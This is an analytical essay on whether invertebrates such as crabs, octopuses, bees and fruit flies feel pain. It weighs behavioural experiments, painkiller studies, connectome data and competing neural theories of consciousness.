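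A more flexible reflex might still explain both results. Birch and colleagues note that even sea anemones have reflexes that another stimulus, such as the presence of another anemone, can inhibit. The smell of a predator might inhibit a hermit crab's escape in much the same way. To meet their criterion for trade-offs, an animal has to weigh harm and reward in a common currency. The voltage results suggest that hermit crabs may do this, since they seem to tolerate more shock when they have a better shell, but a convincing test would vary both the shock and the shell quality over several levels.

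Many of the shocked crabs stayed in their shells, and the researchers later offered them an empty one. These crabs approached the new shell sooner than unshocked crabs did, and inspected it for less time before moving in. In one experiment the researchers offered the shell 20 seconds after the shock, and in another the effect was still present after 24 hours. No reflex lasts that long after its stimulus. But the shock may have lowered the value of the old shell in the crab's decision-making without the crab feeling anything.

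Elwood (2025), in *Changing priorities about protective shelters*, finds that a range of crustaceans that hide in dark places leave a shelter if they receive shocks inside it. They leave more readily as the voltage rises, and less readily when they appear to have more to lose by leaving. Crustaceans that receive shocks *outside* a shelter hide more, which helps them survive predators. A fixed escape response can't account for these opposite reactions to the same stimulus.

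Experiments with shore crabs show that the results of a learning test can depend heavily on its design. In one experiment, crabs in a brightly lit area chose between two dark shelters, and some received a shock in the one they chose. Most of the shocked crabs returned to the same shelter on the next trial, but on the trial after that they were significantly more likely than the others to switch. In another experiment, crabs had access to only one shelter at a time for ten trials. When they could then choose between two, they didn't avoid the one where they had been shocked. The second experiment alone might have led to the conclusion that shore crabs can't learn to avoid harm.

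### Octopuses and the chamber with the anaesthetic

A severed octopus arm still withdraws from acid, so withdrawal is no better a marker of pain in octopuses than in crabs. Robyn Crook's experiment, published in 2021, tested what octopuses learn about places where they have been hurt or found relief. Pain researchers use similar tests on rodents. According to *“Bedside-to-Bench” Behavioral Outcomes in Animal Models of Pain*, rodents learn to avoid a chamber they associate with an injection of acetic acid, and the painkiller clonidine suppresses this avoidance.

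Crook used four groups of seven or eight pygmy octopuses (*Octopus bocki*). She first recorded whether each animal preferred a chamber with dots or one with stripes. She then injected some of the octopuses with dilute acetic acid and confined them in the chamber they had preferred. They later avoided that chamber, whereas octopuses given only salt water didn't change their preference. Another group received the acid and then the local anaesthetic lidocaine, and spent 20 minutes in the chamber they had initially liked less. These octopuses came to prefer that chamber. Lidocaine didn't change the preferences of octopuses that had not received acid.

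The acid also made octopuses groom the injected spot with their beaks, sometimes stripping away skin. Crook recorded continuing activity in the nerves that connect the arms to the brain, and lidocaine stopped it.

A reflex in an octopus's arm could explain a sudden withdrawal, but not a later choice between two chambers, because that choice requires the octopus to remember where something happened. The octopus could still have learned this without feeling anything. Birch and colleagues accept that humans can learn simple associations unconsciously, and nobody knows exactly which kinds of learning require conscious experience.

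Schnell and colleagues also identify a missing control. To show that the octopuses valued the anaesthetic, Crook would have needed a group that received acid and then salt water instead of lidocaine, before spending the same 20 minutes in the less preferred chamber. An octopus that avoids the dotted chamber is likely to spend more time in the striped one whether or not it found relief there. The existing groups are convincing evidence that acid made the octopuses avoid a place, but weaker evidence that the octopuses wanted pain relief.

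For this reason Schnell and colleagues have only medium confidence that octopuses value pain relief, whereas the 2021 report had high confidence. In their discussion they count six criteria that octopuses meet with high or very high confidence, but their abstract still gives seven and describes the evidence as very strong. On the 2021 scale, six would be strong rather than very strong evidence, the same grade as true crabs. Schnell and colleagues also found no properly controlled test of trade-offs in any cephalopod, the group that includes octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. Researchers have studied trade-offs in hermit crabs, but there is no firm evidence of them in octopuses, even though octopuses have the best overall score of any invertebrate.

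### Bumblebees, heat and sugar

Trade-offs are easier to study in bees because they will make many trips for sugar. In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022) let 41 foragers from eight colonies, one at a time, into an arena with four feeders. Two feeders always contained a 40 per cent sugar solution, and the other two contained 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent, depending on the bee's group. The two pairs were marked with different colours. All four feeders were unheated at first, and then the researchers heated the pair that always held 40 per cent to 55 °C.

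Bees offered 40 per cent sugar in every feeder took half of their feeds from the two heatable feeders before the heating and 30 per cent afterwards, so the heat put them off. But the weaker the sugar in the unheated feeders, the more the bees kept feeding from the hot ones. The sugar in the unheated feeders affected the bees' choices more once the 40 per cent feeders were hot, so their usual preference for stronger sugar doesn't seem to explain the whole pattern. The statistical evidence for this is modest (*P* = 0.039, from 32 bees). If heat had made no difference to the effect of the alternatives, a result at least this marked would occur by chance about 4 per cent of the time.

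The bees also seem to have learned which feeders were which. On average, a bee landed on a feeder without feeding 2.45 times in its first trip and 1.09 times in its last. This suggests that bees came to choose feeders from a distance by colour or position, instead of sampling the sugar and heat each time. Gibbons and colleagues conclude that the trade-off took place in the brain. This rules out an explanation that the hermit crab experiments leave open, that one stimulus directly dampens the response to another when both are present.

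But the bees could have weighed the heat without feeling pain. Pattrick, Symington and colleagues (2023), in *Bumblebees negotiate a trade-off between nectar quality and floral biomechanics*, gave bumblebees artificial flowers with slippery surfaces that varied in how hard they were to handle. The bees balanced this difficulty against the concentration of sugar, and their choices fitted a strategy of collecting the most energy per unit of time. Nothing in that experiment was harmful. If bees weigh effort against sugar, they might weigh heat in the same way.

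There is a similar dispute about bees, which seem optimistic after an unexpected drop of sugar in that they respond more readily to an ambiguous signal. *Do Insects Have Emotions?* suggests that the sugar merely increases their motivation to feed. Chittka, Skeels and colleagues, in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, reply that motivation is itself a mental state, so this replaces one emotional explanation with another. Their reply is not sufficient, since a state that drives behaviour need not be felt. Chittka and colleagues themselves mention that even decapitated cockroaches can stop trying to escape from shocks, which in an intact animal might look like despair.

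### Experiments with painkillers

Drugs might help distinguish pain from protective behaviour that involves no feeling. If a drug that relieves human pain also stops an animal from rubbing a wound, perhaps the animal was in pain. Elwood's *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* describes an early test in which researchers brushed one antenna of each glass prawn with either water or the local anaesthetic benzocaine, and later with acetic acid or caustic soda. Prawns without the anaesthetic groomed the antenna and rubbed it against the tank. Benzocaine reduced both responses, but it didn't reduce the rubbing that followed a pinch.

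The prolonged attention to one antenna goes beyond a simple reflex. But benzocaine blocks the sensory signal before it reaches the brain, so it would interrupt the grooming whether or not the animal felt pain. A drug that acts in the brain would be more informative.

In earlier experiments, morphine reduced crabs' responses to shock, but it also reduced their escape from a moving shadow. Barr and Elwood therefore gave shore crabs either morphine or an injection of water, and over 20 trials let them enter a dark shelter, where some received shocks. If morphine relieved pain, the crabs given it should have been more willing to enter a shelter with shocks. Instead, they went limp and entered less often during the first ten trials, whether or not they received shocks. In the last ten, they behaved like the crabs given water. Morphine may have reduced responses in the earlier experiments by making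 crabs less responsive in general, not by relieving pain.

After repeated shocks, crayfish in a cross-shaped maze avoided the two brightly lit arms more than usual. Shocked crayfish that then received chlordiazepoxide, an anti-anxiety drug for humans, used the bright arms as much as crayfish that had never had a shock. Sedation doesn't explain this effect, because a sluggish animal would hardly explore more. The experiment rules out a brief reflex and suggests that crayfish and humans share some of the chemistry of anxiety, but that chemistry might make a crayfish cautious without any feeling of fear.

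The 2026 study of Norway lobsters, *Effects of analgesia on the response to a noxious stimulus*, has more of the controls that such work needs. The researchers divided 105 males into seven groups of 15. They left one group undisturbed, handled three without shocking them, and gave three a ten-second shock. In each set of three, one group received lidocaine in the water, one received an injection of aspirin, and one received neither. The unshocked groups show what each drug does by itself. A pilot study had also found that lidocaine sedated lobsters at 120 milligrams per litre but not at the 80 used in the experiment.

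Those precautions were sensible, since the lobsters that received drugs did a lot of grooming and scratching. The researchers also counted tail flips, which are rapid escape movements, during the shock. These could be reflexes, so a drug that reduces them may only be blocking nociception. The study's hypotheses are also about nociception.

The clearest negative result comes from a 2017 honeybee experiment, *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees*, in which injured and uninjured bees could choose between plain sugar solution and sugar solution with morphine. Injured bees ate more overall but showed no greater preference for the morphine. Such a preference would have been hard to explain as a reflex. Its absence fits the view that the bees felt no pain, but it also fits the simpler explanation that morphine has no effect on bees, in which case a bee in pain would have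 no reason to prefer it. Elwood notes that there is no evidence of morphine receptors in insects. The researchers recommended testing for trade-offs instead, as Gibbons and colleagues did with bumblebees in 2022.

### Strengths and bias of the method

That recommendation was useful even though nobody had settled what consciousness is. Someone who believes that feeling depends on a particular circuit and someone who has no theory at all can agree on whether bees tolerate heat for sugar. Schnell and colleagues designed their criteria to fit many views of what sentience does for an animal, but they assume that it has something to do with integrating information. Their method therefore needs some theory, though much less than a complete account of consciousness.

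The missing control in Crook's experiment lowered confidence about octopuses, but another study raised confidence about cuttlefish. In *Impact of Lidocaine on Pain-Related Grooming in Cuttlefish*, researchers worked with 41 animals, injecting acid into one arm in some groups of six and adding lidocaine in others. Schnell and colleagues report that cuttlefish injected with acid brushed the spot with their arms, while those given a sham treatment did not. Partly as a result, Schnell and colleagues have high confidence that cuttlefish protect their injuries flexibly, compared with medium confidence in the 2021 report.

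Little-studied animals can't benefit in this way. Nautiluses, shelled relatives of octopuses, meet only one of the eight criteria at high confidence, mainly because hardly anyone has tested them. Researchers may also describe the same behaviour differently in different animals. Chittka and colleagues complain that scientists call it fear conditioning when a rat learns to avoid a signal that precedes a shock, but "just" classical conditioning when a fly does.

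The criteria also cover only pain. Birch argues that some animals may be sentient but unable to feel pain, and would accept sophisticated learning, attention, working memory or planning as other evidence of sentience. Andrews and colleagues want more research on feelings such as joy, and on methods that don't harm animals. Chittka and colleagues describe an example in which bumblebees repeatedly rolled small balls without any reward, and young bees did so more than old ones.

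Even for pain, the list is biased towards animals that respond to injury as mammals do. Injured squid react sooner to threats and flee for longer, but they don't groom or guard the wound, even though in one study they could apparently reach it, because they handled other areas nearby. This may be because they don't register exactly where they are hurt. Recordings show that after an injury, a squid's nerve cells become more sensitive on the far side of the body as well as near the wound, which may make the animal generally vigilant. If that state feels bad, researchers can't detect it by looking for wound-tending. A squid might still learn to prefer a place where an anaesthetic had calmed it, but nobody has tried that test on any cephalopod except the octopus.

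## The view that feeling needs circuits that predict the brain's own processing

Neuroscientists Brian Key and Oressia Zalucki and philosopher Deborah Brown, all at the University of Queensland, think an animal can learn, choose and guard a wound without feeling anything. So they would not accept Crook's experiment as evidence of pain, even if someone repeated it with the missing control and injured octopuses still came to prefer the chamber where an anaesthetic had worked. They would rather examine an animal's nervous system. In *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* (2021), they conclude that fruit flies can't feel pain, because the fly's brain lacks circuits that predict its own processing of harmful stimuli.

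The argument that the fly does not feel depends on a theory of what feeling requires, so we need to know whether feeling needs circuits that predict the brain's own processing, and whether the fly lacks them.

### From structure to feeling

The general argument is clearest in a later paper by the same authors, Key, Zalucki and Brown (2022), *A First Principles Approach to Subjective Experience*. In outline:

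1. Feeling depends on specific neural computations, and not merely on neurons firing.
2. Structure determines function, so a nervous system can perform a computation only if its circuits allow it.
3. To feel a stimulus, a brain must be aware of its own processing of that stimulus.
4. This awareness requires a circuit that predicts the result of the processing, and a further circuit that predicts those predictions.
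5. Therefore, an animal without such circuits cannot feel.

Premise 1 is probably true. C fibres, a type of sensory nerve fibre, can fire without causing any sensation, and they also respond to harmless warmth, cold and pressure. These facts count against the view, held by some philosophers, that pain is the firing of C fibres.

*Designing Brains for Pain* (Key and Brown, 2018) illustrates premise 2 with wings. Flying animals' wings vary greatly in shape, but they share the features that produce lift, and an animal without those features can at best glide. Naked mole rats are an example closer to pain. Altered ion channels stop their sensory neurons from responding to acid, so acid doesn't seem to hurt them. Someone who believes that crabs or flies feel pain could accept both premises.

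The reasoning behind premise 3 is that a brain receives only neural signals, not the stimulus itself, so whatever it feels must come from information about those signals. Key and colleagues also point out that patients who are unaware of a stimulus, because of an anaesthetic or a brain injury, do not feel it.

The argument uses "aware" in two senses. A patient who is aware of a burn feels it, and it is close to a truism that nobody feels a burn without being aware of it in this sense. But the paper defines awareness as a system having information about its own internal state, which a machine could have without feeling anything. The example of the patients supports the truism but doesn't show that feeling requires awareness in the technical sense. Better evidence comes from damage to brain regions beyond the early sensory areas, which can disrupt experience. This suggests that feeling requires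 further processing of sensory signals, though that processing need not be a form of self-monitoring.

### How the model works

Key and colleagues explain premise 4 with a fire alarm. A smoke detector sends a signal that sets off the alarm, but nothing in the device registers how the signal relates to the alarm. An engineer could add a monitor that receives a copy of the signal and predicts whether the alarm will sound, and another part that checks the predictions. On their definition, the device would then have some awareness of its own processing, and more accurate predictions would give it more awareness, but they don't suggest that it would feel anything.

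Their model of the brain has the same parts, plus a second monitor:

- The *sensory pathway* receives signals about harm and produces an output, such as a command to pull back a limb.
- The *local model* is a forward model, a circuit that receives a copy of a pathway's input and predicts that pathway's output.
- A *comparator* subtracts the prediction from the actual output and returns the error to the local model, which adjusts itself.
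- The *global model* is another forward model. It receives the same sensory input together with signals from across the brain, and predicts what the local model will predict. It also learns from its errors, and it broadcasts its prediction to the rest of the brain.

The predictions also influence the processing beneath them. The global model biases the local model towards its own prediction, and the local model does the same to the sensory pathway.

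Suppose a burn sends an input of strength 10 into the pathway, which produces a withdrawal command of strength 6. The local model multiplies any input by 0.5, so it predicts 5. The comparator subtracts 5 from 6 and returns an error of 1. If the local model corrects half of each error, it will then multiply by 0.55 and predict 5.5 the next time it receives an input of 10.

Meanwhile the animal is fleeing a predator, and other parts of its brain send the global model a signal of −2. The global model multiplies the sensory input by 0.6 and adds this signal, which gives 4. The local model predicted 5, so the global model also has an error of 1 to learn from. Its prediction of 4 lowers the local model's prediction from 5 to, say, 4.5, which lowers the withdrawal command from 6 to 5.25. The burn therefore interferes a little less with the escape. The global model also broadcasts the 4 across the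 brain, and on this view that signal could go on to become conscious.

The forward models must calculate their predictions, so a circuit that stored a fixed response for every input would not qualify. The models must also lie outside the pathway they monitor. Key and Brown say that otherwise the monitoring and the processing could corrupt each other, and the prediction would not be available to the whole system.

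Key and Brown argue that a single forward model is not enough for feeling, because the cerebellum uses forward models to control movement and people don't need a cerebellum to feel. A local model also has no information about anything outside its own pathway. They compare it to a neural network that predicts a power station's energy output from the coal going in. Human operators supervise the network and take account of things missing from its data, such as deliveries and financial markets. In their account, the global model has the same supervisory role in the brain.

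These are good reasons to think that two stacked models control behaviour better than one, but weaker reasons to think that feeling requires them. Key and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can also combine several independent models, and object mainly that these need a lot of coordination. An animal with a less efficient arrangement might control its behaviour less well but still feel.

Key and Brown also made a concession in 2018 that is harder to reconcile with premise 4. They described internal models as just one way for a system to monitor itself. Working memory could keep a copy of a stimulus and compare it with later input, and they would count this as a level of awareness too. If so, awareness in their technical sense doesn't always require a forward model. They left the role of working memory for future research, but the later papers still claim that the stacked models are necessary.

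### The three tests and the human brain

Key and colleagues derive three tests from the model. An animal must have separate neural regions that make the predictions, calculate the errors, adjust the models and use the predictions to control the pathway. Suitable nerve fibres must connect those regions, and the regions must operate in the right order and at the right time. The tests don't require a cerebral cortex, but Key and colleagues believe that the human cortex passes all three when it processes harmful stimuli.

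The table shows where Key and Brown locate each part of the model, and roughly how long after a painful stimulus activity begins there.

| Part of the model | Proposed human region | Activity begins |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory pathway | Posterior mid-cingulate cortex | 120 milliseconds |
| Local model | Secondary somatosensory cortex | 120 milliseconds |
| Global model | Posterior insula | 120 milliseconds |
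| Comparator | Anterior insula | 140 milliseconds |

Researchers measured these times with electrodes inside people's brains while heating their hands with a laser. The subjects lifted a finger when they felt pain, on average 349 milliseconds after the pulse. A command from the motor cortex takes about 20 milliseconds to reach the hand, so Key and Brown estimate that the pain began by about 329 milliseconds. Activity in most of the regions had peaked by then.

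This order fits the model, in which three regions receive the signal in parallel and then send their outputs to the comparator. (Other recordings suggest that the posterior insula starts later, at around 180 milliseconds.) But the same order would fit any theory in which several areas process a harmful stimulus and pass the results to the anterior insula.

The evidence about what each region computes is uneven. Imaging studies link the anterior insula to monitoring errors, which is roughly what a comparator does. For the local model, Key and Brown cite findings that the strength of activity in the secondary somatosensory cortex predicts whether people will become aware of a touch. Researchers can therefore predict awareness from this activity, but that doesn't show that the region itself predicts the output of the cingulate cortex, as the model requires.

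### Following a harmful signal through the fly

Key and colleagues chose the fruit fly, *Drosophila*, because neuroscientists study it more than any other insect. They begin with the larva, which has nociceptors in every segment of its body. Heat or a harsh touch makes it bend and then roll over like a corkscrew. Researchers can produce the rolling by switching these neurons on with light, and prevent it by silencing them. The larva therefore has the first part of the model, a sensory pathway that detects harm and triggers a response.

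The signal goes first to the nerve cord, which resembles a spinal cord. There the nociceptors excite interneurons, neurons that link other neurons, and these drive the motor neurons that make the larva roll. The paper finds no comparator here, and no local model, because no separate circuit receives a copy of the input. This is convincing, but few people would expect a fly to feel pain in its nerve cord. Other interneurons carry the signal to the brain, and what happens there matters more.

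In the brain, the signal reaches the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning. If a larva repeatedly meets an odour together with something harmful, such as very concentrated salt, it learns to avoid the odour. Kenyon cells in the mushroom body respond to the odour and excite output neurons, which promote avoidance. Neurons that release dopamine compare the activity of some output neurons with the incoming signal about harm and send the difference back to the Kenyon cells, which adjust. The paper calls these dopamine neurons comparators.

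One of their three reasons for denying that this circuit could produce pain is that the dopamine neurons mix signals about odour and harm, and so can't represent pain alone. But any comparator mixes two signals, and on their own account the global model's prediction might become conscious, not the comparator's error.

Flies still respond to harmful stimuli after researchers destroy the mushroom body or silence the dopamine neurons. The paper gives this as another reason to think the mushroom body doesn't monitor the pathway, but its model would lead us to expect the same result even if the mushroom body did. The paper itself says that an animal without a forward model can still respond, because the basic pathway doesn't depend on one.

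Their strongest reason is that the circuit predicts events in the outside world, whereas the local model is supposed to predict the result of the brain's own processing. The mushroom body learns, for example, that an odour means harm. The dopamine neurons are part of a learning loop, but the authors argue that this loop can't assess how the whole pathway turns harmful inputs into outputs.

In adult flies, electric shocks to the legs also activate the fan-shaped body, a region that combines information from several senses. Researchers let flies choose between two arms of a chamber, one electrified. Silencing some neurons in this region made the flies avoid the shock less, and activating those neurons with light was enough to cause avoidance. Silencing them also weakened the flies' avoidance of an odour they had learned to associate with shock.

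Key and colleagues infer from the last result that the fan-shaped body controls movement and has no part in pain, because a fly avoiding the odour isn't receiving a shock. Similarly, people don't feel pain when they respond to a warning signal alone. However, the region also responds to the shock itself, and it could have more than one function.

The authors also argue that a comparator would need the complete output of the fan-shaped body, but only some of that structure's neurons connect to the mushroom body and the dopamine neurons. They reject the lateral horn, which helps control both innate and learned responses, for similar reasons.

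They accept that several regions of the fly's brain process harmful signals in parallel, but deny that any region monitors this processing from outside or has the right connections to compare predictions with results. They therefore base their verdict on the tests for separate regions and suitable connections, and give no timings for the fly.

Key and Brown had already reached the same conclusion about octopuses, partly because the brain lobe best placed to act as a comparator can't send errors back to the lobes that supply its input. By 2022 their list of organisms that most likely lack experience included plants, insects, molluscs and fish, but not crabs.

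### The complete wiring diagrams

In 2021, Key and colleagues noted that knowledge of the connections between regions of the fly's brain was still emerging. Winding, Pedigo and colleagues (2023) mapped the entire brain of a young fly larva in *The connectome of an insect brain*. They traced 3,016 neurons, 480 of which bring signals into the brain, and about 548,000 synapses, the junctions through which neurons pass signals.

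They found that 41 per cent of the brain's neurons send signals back to at least one of the neurons that send signals to them, either directly or through a chain of up to five connections. The neurons around the learning centre are among those with the most such feedback. On average, 57 per cent of the neurons downstream of a dopamine neuron send signals back to it, compared with 0.1 per cent for a Kenyon cell.

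Key and colleagues had described the mushroom body, lateral horn and fan-shaped body as forming a "feedforward pathway for motor control". That description is hard to reconcile with so much recurrence, and it already fit poorly with their own statement that activity passes back and forth between these regions. But recurrence alone doesn't refute their view. They knew about the feedback in the mushroom body, and in 2022 they said that feedback matters only if it contributes to a computation that feeling requires. A loop might keep a signal going without contributing to any such computation.

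Descending neurons, which carry commands out of the brain, provide more relevant evidence. Winding and colleagues report that 37 per cent of those that run to the nerve cord also form synapses with other brain neurons, so the brain appears to receive copies of its own motor commands. These signals reach all the dopamine neurons of the learning centre, at least indirectly, as well as two pairs of neurons that carry information about harm. Signals from the nociceptors also reach dopamine neurons, along a route of five connections that earlier experiments had shown to work.

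So neurons that already act as comparators have access to information about both the harmful input and the resulting command. The copies also come from the same neurons that carry the command, rather than from a separate group that might send a different signal. Key and colleagues require this because a comparator with an inexact copy would produce false errors. But they also require the comparator to receive the whole output, and most of the neurons that descend to the nerve cord do not form these synapses in the brain.

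The diagram can't show whether any of these neurons predicts a command. It records which neurons connect and through how many synapses, and the method Winding and colleagues used to trace signals treats excitation and inhibition alike. To find a local model, researchers would have to record neurons whose activity anticipates a command and changes after an error. To find a global model, they would also have to record neurons whose activity anticipates those predictions.

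The adult fly brain is far larger. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps 139,255 neurons in one female fly and 54.5 million synapses between them. The map leaves out the nerve cord, so researchers can't use it alone to trace a signal from a nociceptor in the leg to the brain. It does include the neurons that enter the brain from below, and researchers can use it to check claims about where the fan-shaped body sends its output.

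*Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, an analysis of the adult map, reports that about 30 per cent of the neurons belong to a "rich club" of highly connected neurons that are also densely connected with one another. Some of them may gather signals from many sources or send signals widely, and a global model would have to do both. In an earlier study, *Building a functional connectome of the Drosophila central complex*, Franconville, Beron and Jayaraman (2018) tested the connections between 70 pairs of cell types in the central complex, which contains the fan-shaped body. They found many inputs, few output channels and highly recurrent connections.

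The fly's brain therefore has feedback, copies of some of its motor commands and neurons that may integrate signals widely. Key and colleagues could still be right that it has no stacked forward models, but defending that claim today would require going through the complete wiring diagrams and ruling out each candidate, rather than surveying only the main regions.

### What the authors do not claim

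Key and colleagues claim that the architecture is necessary for feeling, not that it is sufficient, so finding it in a fly would not show that the fly feels pain. They also describe everything in the model, including the global model's prediction, as *preconscious*. They don't say what further process would be needed to make the prediction conscious.

The authors are less consistent about how firmly they rule out feeling in flies. In the introduction to the 2021 paper, they say they are not trying to prove that insects lack experience, but are answering people who think there is enough evidence to reject the null hypothesis, the default assumption that insects feel nothing. They also call their conclusion defeasible, meaning new evidence could overturn it. In the abstract, however, they say flatly that fruit flies "cannot feel pain". The cautious version is much easier to defend, but it is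 compatible with a fair chance that flies feel pain.

### One hypothesis among many

Key and colleagues criticise several other accounts of what consciousness requires, including the theories that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely and that a mental state becomes conscious when the brain represents itself as being in that state. They object that neither theory explains why the process it describes should feel like something. But they admit that their own model doesn't explain this either, so the objection gives no reason to prefer their model.

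Key and colleagues can reply that it is possible to identify something feeling requires without fully explaining feeling. That is true, but supporters of the other theories can say the same about their own conditions. Key and colleagues also point out that their model shares features with these theories, since the global model broadcasts its prediction and each forward model represents processing that has already happened elsewhere. This overlap lends some support to the idea that feeling requires more than early sensory processing, but little to the specific claim that the extra processing must consist of two forward models with comparators.

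The 2021 paper also replies that even people who reject the model must explain how the fly's circuits could produce feeling, when nothing known about them requires it. This is a fair challenge to anyone who claims to know that flies feel pain. But nobody can explain how human circuits produce feeling either, and no one concludes from this that humans don't feel.

### Whether the model was fitted to the human cortex

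Key and Brown say that they built their model from general design principles, many of them from engineering, rather than by reverse-engineering the human brain, and only then looked for it in the cortex. They deny what a critic might also suspect, that they described the human cortex in abstract terms and then faulted the fly for not matching the description. The 2021 paper makes the separation between the model and the cortex less clear, since it says that the cortex offers insight into the computations that generate experience.

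The suspicion is connected to multiple realizability, the thesis that different physical structures can produce the same mental state. If this is true of pain, an animal could feel it without circuits like ours. Key and Brown answer that different structures can still share an abstract design, as different kinds of wings do. Their detailed example is that many animals move by contracting muscles on one side of the body while relaxing those on the other. In leeches, fish and mammals, neurons that cross the midline inhibit the motor neurons on the opposite side. In nematode worms, a motor neuron excites an inhibitory motor neuron on the opposite side, which relaxes the muscles there. The wiring differs, but in both cases the crossing connection relaxes one side while the other contracts.

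The example partly undermines their argument. A biologist who had studied only leeches, fish and mammals might have concluded that this kind of movement requires crossing neurons that inhibit motor neurons directly, which would wrongly rule out the way nematodes move. Biologists can correct that mistake by watching nematodes move. Nobody can see whether a fly feels pain, so if the model's requirement is only a peculiarity of human brains, there may be no comparable way to find out.

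Brain damage provides a possible test in humans. Key and Brown place both the comparator and the global model in the insula, but a patient called Roger had extensive damage to the insula on both sides and still felt pain normally. They reply that 22 per cent of his left insula and all of his left secondary somatosensory cortex survived. They also say that researchers tested him about 30 years after the damage, by which time his brain could have reorganised itself. They make a similar reply about another patient, B, who still felt pain despite extensive damage that included the insula. They add that the insula isn't strictly necessary, since other cortical regions might contain the same kinds of circuit.

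These answers are reasonable, but the standard is looser for humans than for flies. Key and Brown allow that Roger's circuit may be somewhere else, since he feels pain without most of his insula. But they and Zalucki conclude that the fly lacks the circuit because its known regions don't match the model. They also require exact copies of signals in the fly, whereas much of their evidence about humans shows only that two regions connect, or become active in a certain order.

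Part of this difference can be justified. Roger can tell people that he is in pain, so if the model is correct, he must have the circuit somewhere. A fly can't report anything, so there is no similar reason to think its brain contains a circuit nobody has found. But this defence of treating Roger more leniently assumes that the model is correct, so his case can't also be evidence for the model.

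## Other accounts of the information flow that matters

Roger still feels pain after losing most of his insula, which is less surprising if feeling doesn't depend on the insula or any other part of the cortex. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker places the basis of human consciousness in the midbrain, an older region that fish also have. Key and colleagues describe the same part of a fish's brain as "non-feeling". Other researchers variously think that feeling requires signals to return to earlier stages of processing, to reach many parts of the brain at once, or to form a whole of a certain kind. Judging an animal by its neural architecture requires choosing among these accounts, and the choice can determine whether a fish or an insect is given moral consideration.

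### The midbrain and the children without a cortex

An animal that moves around has to choose a target, choose an action and rank its needs, and each choice depends on the others. Merker (2016), in *Insects join the consciousness fray*, argues that an animal saves energy by settling all three in one place where the relevant information converges. Suppose a hungry fish has food on its left and a moving shadow on its right. It has signals about where the two things are, how hungry it is and which way it is swimming. Merker's proposed interface puts all of these into one set of coordinates centred on the animal, with a decision-making centre inside a map of the body, which is itself inside a map of the world. The fish can then weigh a turn to the left against its other options. Merker thinks this arrangement also gives the animal the perspective of facing a world from inside a body, which he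 regards as the typical condition of sentience.

Merker gives a special role in vertebrates to the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that combines input from several senses and helps to turn the animal towards things. Its counterpart in fish is the tectum. Merker claims that the integrative mechanisms of the midbrain are sufficient for experience even without a cortex, as Birch (2022) explains in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*.

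Merker's best-known evidence comes from children with hydranencephaly, who are born without most of their cerebral cortex. He observed five of them. They responded to sights and sounds, and he described them smiling, laughing and crying in ways that seemed to fit what was happening around them. If these children feel anything, people can feel without most of the cortex.

Key and colleagues object that Merker recorded only his impressions. He didn't test the children's senses systematically or analyse images of their brains. By his own account, such children can keep remnants of cortex at the back of the brain, in the temporal lobes and along the midline, and a cortex damaged early in life can reorganise itself. Key and colleagues add that many of the children's responses are reflexes, which researchers have also seen in adults under ether and in children who lack the midbrain as well as the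 cortex.

The first objection is a good one, since five informal observations are not much evidence on such a large question. But Key and Brown also appealed to surviving tissue to explain Roger's pain. If any remnant of cortex might be enough to produce feeling, hardly any patient could count against the view that feeling requires a cortex. The point about reflexes is weaker, because it shows only that some responses occur without feeling, and a child who smiles at a familiar voice may not be responding by reflex alone.

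Key and colleagues also cite experiments in which removing the superior colliculus from rodents and primates had only modest effects on their vision, whereas damage to the primary visual cortex makes people blind. Klein and Barron (2016) answer arguments of this kind in *Insect consciousness* by distinguishing the capacity to have any experience from the contents of experience. They accept that the cortex shapes the contents, so it doesn't surprise them that someone with a damaged visual cortex stops seeing. That person can still hear music and feel a headache.

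This answer deals with the blindness but not the colliculus. If the colliculus were central to the capacity for experience, losing it should do a great deal of harm. Klein and Barron allow that it is debatable which parts of the midbrain matter most. The experiments seem to me to count against the colliculus more than against the midbrain as a whole.

Klein and Barron's main evidence is that people usually remain conscious after large injuries to the cortex, while injuries beneath it can have profound effects. They also cite a 2012 study by Långsjö and colleagues, who imaged people's brains as they came round from anaesthesia. Consciousness began to return when little of the cortex was active apart from the anterior cingulate. The philosopher Sean Hermanson thinks Klein and Barron overestimate the strength of such evidence, and points out that Långsjö and colleagues considered some cortical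 activity necessary, if only a minimal amount.

Another difficulty is that damage to the midbrain would abolish feeling, as Merker expects, even if the midbrain only kept the cortex running and produced no feeling itself. Unplugging a television makes the picture disappear, though the plug doesn't produce the picture. Children with hydranencephaly matter so much because they might show that the midbrain can produce feeling without the cortex, but the evidence is weakest on this point.

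Jon Mallatt and Todd Feinberg offer a compromise, which Klein and Barron find intriguing. The cortex may have taken over functions that older structures once performed by themselves. Humans might then need a cortex to feel, while fish might not, because their older structures still perform those functions. If that is right, studies of brain-damaged people can't show whether fish feel.

Feinberg and Mallatt look for sensory maps that converge into a unified image of the surroundings, together with complex learning from reward and harm. By these criteria, they include insects among the animals that feel. Key and colleagues reply that the spinal cord and the fish tectum also contain converging maps but feel nothing. The spinal cord is a fair counterexample, because people whose cord has been cut report no feeling below the cut. Fish cannot report what they feel, so calling their tectum "non-feeling"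 assumes the point in dispute.

### A model of the moving body in an insect

Insects don't have a vertebrate midbrain, but they also have to steer a body through the world. When a fly turns 10 degrees to the right, the whole scene slides 10 degrees to the left across its eyes. If the fly couldn't allow for this, it would mistake its own turns for movement in its surroundings. Its brain uses a copy of the turn command to predict the 10-degree slide, then subtracts that from the motion its eyes detect. If the image of one object slides 13 degrees to the left, the remaining 3 degrees come from the object's own movement.

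Barron and Klein, in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (2016), base an argument for insect experience on abilities like this:

1. In vertebrates, midbrain structures build a model of the moving animal in space, from the animal's own point of view.
2. That model is sufficient for subjective experience.
3. Structures in the insect brain perform analogous functions.
4. So insects have the capacity for subjective experience.

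The third premise relies mainly on the central complex, the region that contains the fan-shaped body. This region receives input from several senses, tracks which way the insect is heading and sends its output to circuits that control movement. Birch describes the argument as an argument from analogy backed by a specific theory. Two brains that look quite different can count as alike if they both do the job that matters according to the theory. Premise 2 comes from Merker, so the weaknesses in his evidence also weaken the argument.

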